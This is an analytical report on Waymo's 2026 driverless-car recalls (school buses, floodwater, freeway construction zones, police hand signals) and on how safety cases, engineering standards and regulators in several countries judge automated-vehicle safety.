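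### Whether the school bus remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

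Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

The remedy may have made a difference even though most of the cases came after it. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the remedy, and almost a year passed between that date and the query. Suppose there were 18 cases in the nine weeks before and 25 in the 50 weeks after. Most cases would have come after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 75%. The real numbers are not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is marked as confidential in NHTSA's opening document.

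Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the car and a police force or school district to act. The first case in Waymo's chronology produced no citation. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March. Still, eight months without a citation is encouraging after 20 in Austin alone by the beginning of December.

In the later incidents, Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses after the company had corrected the one conflict it described in its filing, though the query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

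### Slowing down for floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as one where, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable. Waymo recalled 3,791 units with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

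The car had detected the hazard, so sensing was not the main failure. Waymo does not explain why the car kept going. The problem occurred only on faster roads, which suggests that the planner treated stopping there as dangerous. It can be, because the next driver may arrive at 40 mph and not expect a stationary car. If the planner was accounting for that risk, slowing down was a compromise between stopping and continuing at the same speed.

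Slowing down is a poor compromise in deep water. It helps in a shallow puddle, where the main danger is that the tyres lose contact with the road at speed. But a watertight two-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres floats once the water is 25 centimetres above its floor, whatever speed it entered at, and its tyres lose much of their grip before that. A formula that rewards every reduction in speed would give the car a better score for slowing down, even though it should not have entered the water at all.

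Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The cars should therefore meet floodwater less often, but when they do, the planner still chooses between stopping and driving through in the same way. The remedy also depends on someone predicting where the water will be.

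In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The 20 April restrictions had evidently not been enough. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

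### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 units that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the ADS may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

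| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
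| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| From 25 June | Driverless freeway trips resume |

Waymo says the six Phoenix entries happened because the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Wrong priorities could therefore have caused at most the seven Bay Area entries, and Waymo does not say how many they did cause. The remedy includes changing the priorities, so Waymo presumably found that they contributed to some of the seven.

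The seven entries show why this is a hard trade-off. A car about to hit a stopped lorry should probably swerve into an empty closed lane, but it should not enter one just to gain a little more room from a van, because workers may be there. The right ranking depends on how serious the other hazard is and how likely it is that someone is in the closed lane. Waymo says the remedy will make the software "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards", but does not specify the new balance between them.

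The remedy also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. A partial response is useful here, unlike in deep water. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 60 mph and about 15 metres from 30 mph. Slowing down protects workers even if the software has not confirmed that the car is in a construction zone, though it also raises the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind.

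Waymo also tried to identify planned construction zones in advance and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

### The November incidents and California's ban

The June remedy did not end the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 that were holding back traffic in all lanes to clear the road ahead, a maneuver called a traffic break. Kelety (2026) gives the dates in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

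California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the November incidents had followed both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

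Waymo's June update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, the improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A patrol vehicle can slow traffic anywhere, so a fix made for one setting can leave a gap in others. Waymo has not said whether this gap caused the incident during the traffic break on Interstate 280.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, the first over closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If that summary is accurate, cars repeatedly entered closed lanes for about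 six weeks before the ban.

The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the same summary, the Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

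The car had obeyed the officer while it could see him. An instruction to stop should apply until the officer cancels it, so the software must remember it. As with the school bus in January, the planner may have ranked its priorities correctly but acted on the wrong facts. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

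### Fixing one pair of priorities at a time

The December remedy ranked staying stopped for a school bus above not impeding another vehicle, and the June remedy gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Many other priorities also have to be ordered correctly. The 19 driving objectives that Chang and colleagues collected form 171 pairs, and the right order within a pair can change with the situation, as it does for a closed lane.

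A complete ranked list would not have prevented all of these failures, even though it would cover every pair of priorities. No list can help if the software misses a closure sign, and the school bus case shows that changing how the software makes predictions can cause an old ranking to start affecting how the car drives.

After changing one component, a developer therefore needs to test situations that seem unrelated to the change. For example, a new method of predicting other road users' intentions needs a test in which the car should stay stopped beside a bus. The test has to check whether the car obeys the law as well as whether it avoids a collision. Waymo does not mention in its filing whether it had run such a test on the August release.

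### No collisions, and human drivers who do the same

In its defence, Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions had resulted from its cars passing school buses, and that the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people remained fully functional as they passed. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall.

It matters that no child was hit, but the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each illegal pass had an unacceptable 1% chance of hitting a child, there would be an 89% chance of no collision in twelve passes and a 77% chance in the 26 cases in Austin and Atlanta.

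A driverless car with working sensors that passes a stopped school bus at low speed is less dangerous than a distracted driver who passes it at 35 mph. But the law requires drivers to stop partly because the bus hides children who walk around it, and the Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child even though its sensors were working.

The record on collisions in construction zones is less complete. Waymo does not say in its June filing whether any occurred. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* found no reported injuries or deaths. Waymo has stated that the later encounters on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Even if one entry in a hundred ended in a crash, thirteen entries would probably all be free of crashes. Passengers may also be frightened without being hurt. One man whose car drove through a construction zone in May, with police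 in pursuit, told CBS News that he had expected to die.

The comparison with human drivers has some merit. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the Waymo car moved. In December 2025, Waymo believed that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). To check this, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet and how many they pass, along with the same figures for human drivers on the same streets, but Waymo's filing contains none of these figures.

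Even if driverless cars passed school buses less often than human drivers do, one software release could give thousands of them the same fault within a few weeks, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. The whole fleet can also improve at once if the company has found the right cause.

The fifth driver on East Oltorf Street had been waiting behind the Waymo car and passed the bus only after the Waymo drove on. While stopped, the Waymo had blocked that driver's lane. A driverless car that obeys the law can make the drivers behind it obey too, but this benefit is lost if the car drives on illegally.

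### What the companies leave out

A recall filing is a short form that the manufacturer fills in about itself. Each of the three Waymo filings is four pages long, including the blank fields. Waymo left "Description of the cause" blank in all three and put its explanation under the description of the defect, with three paragraphs on the school bus problem and one sentence on each of the other two.

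The filings describe the general nature of a mistake but not how serious or common it was. Waymo does not identify the "other freeway hazards" that its cars were avoiding, so readers cannot judge how bad the trade-off was. If the hazard was an imminent crash, entering the closed lane may have been the better choice. Waymo also does not give the depth of the flood, the weights or rankings involved, or the number of times its cars handled the same situation correctly. The school bus recall covers 3,067 cars that had the faulty software, most of which may never have passed a stopped bus.

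The wording of a filing can also change between versions. In the first version of its construction-zone filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. It added the reference to reordering priorities in an amended version on 2 July. NHTSA can demand more information, but much of what it receives stays confidential, including the total number of school bus incidents.

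Recalls also cover only trade-offs that somebody noticed. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, which helped the district document so many cases. No equivalent camera records a car that gives a cyclist too little room or follows a lorry too closely, unless the camera belongs to the company that runs the car.

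## Safety cases, standards and official approval

By the time a company wants to carry passengers, it has results from simulations, track tests and road driving, and a list of past mistakes. None of these alone shows that the cars are safe enough, so somebody has to combine them and decide. The usual tool is a safety case, which starts with a broad claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe on Austin's streets", splits it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each of the smallest ones. Nuclear engineers and offshore oil companies wrote safety cases long before driverless taxis existed.

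### A safety case for staying stopped

A full safety case contains many claims. This invented one covers only the claim that the car stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stays stopped until the lights go off.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Results on recorded buses in rain, glare and heavy traffic | Local buses look like those in the recordings | A district whose buses have a different kind of light |
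| It stops in time | Track tests at several speeds | The bus is visible from far enough away | A bus stop just beyond the crest of a hill |
| It stays stopped | Simulated waits of up to ten minutes | The tests use the software that the cars will run | A later change in how the software predicts the bus's movements |
| Remote staff can't send it on by mistake | Checks on a sample of past answers | Staff see clear pictures of the bus | A wrong answer that the car accepts |
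| The company notices any failure | Its own records, compared with film from cameras on the buses | School districts share their film | More illegal passes in the district's records than in the company's |

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. Waymo has encountered at least two of them. Its August 2025 release changed the predictions, and an agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer.

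Defeaters work in different ways. Film of a car driving past a bus shows that the main claim is false. If someone had mislabelled the recorded buses, the claim might still be true, but the test results would no longer support it. Evidence can also be accurate but irrelevant. If a car waits correctly a thousand times with July's software, that provides little support for a claim about August's software. This kind of gap is easy to miss because every test result is correct.

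Small failure rates also add up. Suppose a fleet meets 1,500 stopped school buses a week and the company will tolerate one illegal pass a week. If each of the first four sub-claims holds in 99.9% of encounters and the failures don't coincide, the car makes a mistake in about 0.4% of encounters, or six times a week. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,500, the company would need about 4,500 test encounters without a failure, and those encounters would have to resemble real ones.

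Arithmetic can't settle whether one illegal pass a week is acceptable. Someone also has to write the exceptions to the rule against passing. For example, a police officer may wave the car past a broken-down bus, but a car that can follow such a signal could also detect one that nobody gave. Each exception reduces needless waiting but adds another way for the car to pass a bus illegally.

### Which standard covers which failure

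Several published standards tell developers what to examine. They differ mainly in the kind of failure they address.

| Standard | Failure it addresses | Example with the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Faults in electronics and their software | A chip fails and the car releases its brakes |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A system that works as designed but falls short | Low sun hides the flashing lights from the cameras |
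| UL 4600 (2020) | Gaps in the safety argument as a whole | Nobody considered a wrong answer from remote staff |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Weaknesses in components that use AI | The training data include few buses seen from the front |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Gaps in the design and testing of a complete Level 3 or 4 vehicle | Each part passes its own tests, but the assembled car drives off |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. In an ordinary car, the driver can often control a fault by braking or steering, which can lower the rating. Developers of driverless cars can rarely lower a rating this way because there is no driver to step in.

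Waymo's 2025 school bus problem fits better under ISO 21448, because no component broke. This standard directs engineers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour in a system without faults, including conditions nobody has thought of yet. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* points out that both standards are based on avoiding "unreasonable risk", the same principle Waymo uses for its releases.

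UL 4600 consists largely of prompts about what a safety case should cover, common mistakes, and requirements for independent assessment. It doesn't set a passing score or prescribe particular road tests. The two newest documents have a lower status than full ISO standards, and ISO may still revise or replace them.

None of the five specifies how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in safety. A developer could satisfy all five with a car that waits one minute behind a parked lorry or with one that waits ten minutes.

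### Waymo's release decisions and its auditor

According to Waymo's 2020 account, the company approves a release when the results of its separate safety programmes together support it. Staff then monitor the cars to see whether they meet the measures used to approve the release. One published criterion is the collision-avoidance test against the NIEON reference driver. Waymo has published few of its other thresholds. It has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself.

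Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. For remote assistance, the auditors looked at training and working practices and spent several days on site.

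Waymo says that its safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such arguments, and guidance from the AVSC, an industry consortium. It says that its remote assistance programme met separate AVSC guidance. An earlier TÜV SÜD review covered only Waymo's work with emergency services. Waymo's announcement of that review quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company had spent years informing industry best practices (Waymo, 2024). Waymo has therefore probably had some influence on the standards that auditors apply to it.

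The audit had a narrow remit, so passing it doesn't mean the cars were independently found to be safe. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a sound procedure for choosing evidence about school buses without checking whether a car stays stopped for one. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, the same month it finished installing its school bus fix, and the wrong answer from Michigan came two months later. That answer doesn't make the audit wrong, since good training can't prevent every mistake.

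### Who decides, and when

Governments use safety cases in quite different ways. This was the position in November 2026:

| Rules | Status | Who judges | Main evidence | Before or after deployment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting final adoption | National approval authorities | Safety case, audit of the company, tests | Before, with reports afterwards | Refusal or loss of approval |
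| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since 2024, framework incomplete | Transport secretary | A "self-driving test" against safety principles | Before, then every year | Fines, suspension or loss of authorisation |
| US federal law | In force | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Crash reports and defect investigations | Mostly after | Recalls and fines |
| California's 2026 rules | In force, some parts phased in | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Test miles and a safety case | Both | Limits on operation, suspension |
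| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Government approval authorities | Safety case and tests | Before, with duties afterwards | No approval for the model |

#### The UN regulation

The regulation that the UN forum voted for in June 2026 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries that are party to the underlying agreement object. United Nations (2026), a legal notice dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so a company wouldn't need to repeat the whole process in each one. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, covers countries outside that system, including the United States.

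A company seeking approval needs a safety case and an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. It must also show that its simulations and other tests are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. The drafts rely more on these requirements and on monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to remarks by a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities can still ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

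The officials who have to apply the text are already finding problems with it. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements with no matching assessment method, and assessment methods with no matching requirement. Japan said it is hard to see why an end-to-end system made a decision, or to reproduce the decision after a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both countries' papers. Japan's point matters for a claim like the one about the bus. An assessor can at least find the rule about staying stopped in a system with ranked rules, but a single trained network may have no such rule, so the argument has to rest almost entirely on testing.

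#### Britain

Under the British Act, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The statement of safety principles that will guide this decision is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026) puts completion of the whole framework in late 2027. Britain has the most developed legal test of how well a driverless car must drive, but no car has yet been assessed against it.

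#### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not yet how an ADS must drive. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, so in the school bus case it judged Waymo's priorities only after the cars had used them in traffic.

This may change, as the Trump administration was working in July 2026 on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also begun to update its guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and road works. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

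Two bills in Congress would go further:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers of automated vehicles to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would also override state laws on automated vehicles, which could remove much of California's system. A House subcommittee approved it by only 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, as The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records.
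- The BUILD America 250 Act covers only commercial vehicles such as lorries. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A House committee approved it by 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, whose title overstates how far the bill had got.

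Neither appears to have become law. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that a new transportation bill, apparently the second of the two, was still in dispute on 18 November.

The lorry bill also shows how much the wording of a requirement matters. It would require a safety case to cover several abilities, and FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* lists "recognizing" school buses as one of them. A car that stopped for a bus and then drove on, as some of Waymo's did, might well meet that requirement.

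#### California

California grants companies permission in stages. A maker of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must also prepare a safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the applicant submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts. Driverless taxis must also meet requirements set by the state's utilities regulator.

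A distance of 50,000 miles is much too short to establish an injury rate. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average human would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. Even a system five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of completing it without one. Testing over 50,000 miles can expose frequent faults, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare ones.

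After deployment, California's DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without banning them entirely. Its freeway ban on Waymo was one such restriction. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send a manufacturer a formal notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Companies must also report their mileage, hard braking and cases where a car gets stuck. If the state publishes these figures, outsiders could begin to compare operators that have so far kept their mileage private.

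#### China

China's standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. Manufacturers must maintain safety processes throughout a vehicle's life and carry out simulation, track and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the standard's final approval, lists an assessment of the safety case alongside tests of whether the vehicle conforms, so a company would need both a good argument that its vehicle is safe and a vehicle that passes the tests. Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that China has already granted some conditional approvals at Level 3.

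### What counts as careful and competent

Most of these systems compare the car with a human driver, so how strict they are depends largely on which driver they choose. The commissions that advised the British government on the law considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average driver is the easiest of the three to beat, while hardly any human could be sure of meeting the second standard.

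Britain's Act requires principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The draft principles set the minimum at the careful and competent standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the department did not set a higher standard because nobody has defined one, it could conflict with the UN regulation, and it might delay cars that would prevent injuries. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

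The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, risk varies between types of road, and police records are incomplete in some areas. Crash figures also arrive too late for the first decision. The draft therefore describes behaviour in ten principles, on matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding safely to emergency services.

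The department infers from this that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This reasoning seems to overlook that an examiner can see whether a car usually drives well, but serious harm often comes from rare mistakes. The hypothetical car that mishandles 0.4% of school buses would pass a driving test with ten buses in it 96% of the time. The annual review of the fleet's performance could catch some of these mistakes, but only after they happen.

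It is also unclear who counts as a careful and competent driver. People in the department's workshops found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a test for automated lane keeping, proposes defining this driver as somebody who drives well enough to begin training as a driving examiner. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a UN-level proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea, with no approach considered better than another.

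This leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion. In the Santa Monica collision, a reference driver like NIEON would probably have done worse than the car if it had started from the same speed, but an examiner who judged behaviour could ask whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. The proposal would allow both methods, and they could lead to opposite verdicts on the same car.

### Why a good average may not be enough

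Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who examined both RSS and the Cruise crash, was the main author of UL 4600. He has long argued that beating the average human driver is not enough, partly because the average can hide a transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 40 and 30. Total injuries would fall by 42%, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%, and most pedestrians would gain nothing from the service.

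The British draft says that driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", although it doesn't define "disproportionate". Waymo's crash record is reassuring for large groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, but it covers only Waymo's cars. An increase in risk is harder to detect for small groups. If wheelchair users in a city would normally suffer two injuries a year and driverless cars doubled the risk, there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer injuries in a given year. Because crash figures may take years to reveal a problem, developers need to test how well their cars recognise wheelchair users.

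Koopman's other main objection is that driving better than average doesn't excuse negligence. A court would still find a driver with a spotless thirty-year record at fault if she ran a red light and hit someone. Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose holding a computer driver to the same duty of care. Under their approach, Waymo's injury record would not excuse its cars for passing a stopped school bus.

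Supporters of faster deployment reply that strictness can also lead to deaths. If cars with 30% fewer fatal crashes could take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 30 more deaths. This is a serious argument against keeping such cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, but a much weaker one for tolerating a known fault, because a regulator doesn't have to stop the whole fleet. Keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day, as Austin's school district asked, would have given up only a small part of the benefit.

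### Companies as judges of their own safety

A weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to deploy the car usually writes them. Its staff start from the conclusion that the car is safe and look for evidence to support it. Critics including Koopman warn that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes.

The best-known example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people responsible had assumed that a type with decades of service must be safe, and had misjudged the hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire started. The inquiry also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss,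 which is some evidence in favour of careful safety cases.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether writing a safety case helps driverless car developers find more faults. It plausibly does. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe relied on an attentive safety driver, and anyone who had to write down that assumption and list what could make it false would have had reason to check the camera recordings, although a team could still have left the assumption unchecked.

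Waymo says it designed its method to minimise confirmation bias. Independent assessors can also help reduce this bias if they look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) as well as checking the procedure. Regulators can do the same only if they see the safety case. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objected that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that the draft bill would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

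The alternative to a safety case is a fixed performance test. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, the free-market think tank that publishes Reason, says there is no agreement yet on what the standard should be or how to test it, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). He supports safety cases because they are more flexible. He is probably right about driving as a whole, because a short list of tests would cover very little of it and companies could tune their cars to pass.

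For some individual claims, though, a test is easy to agree on. A regulator could park a school bus on a track with its lights flashing, leave it there for ten minutes, and repeat the test in simulation after every major software release. A car that drove off would fail, no matter how good the company's argument was.
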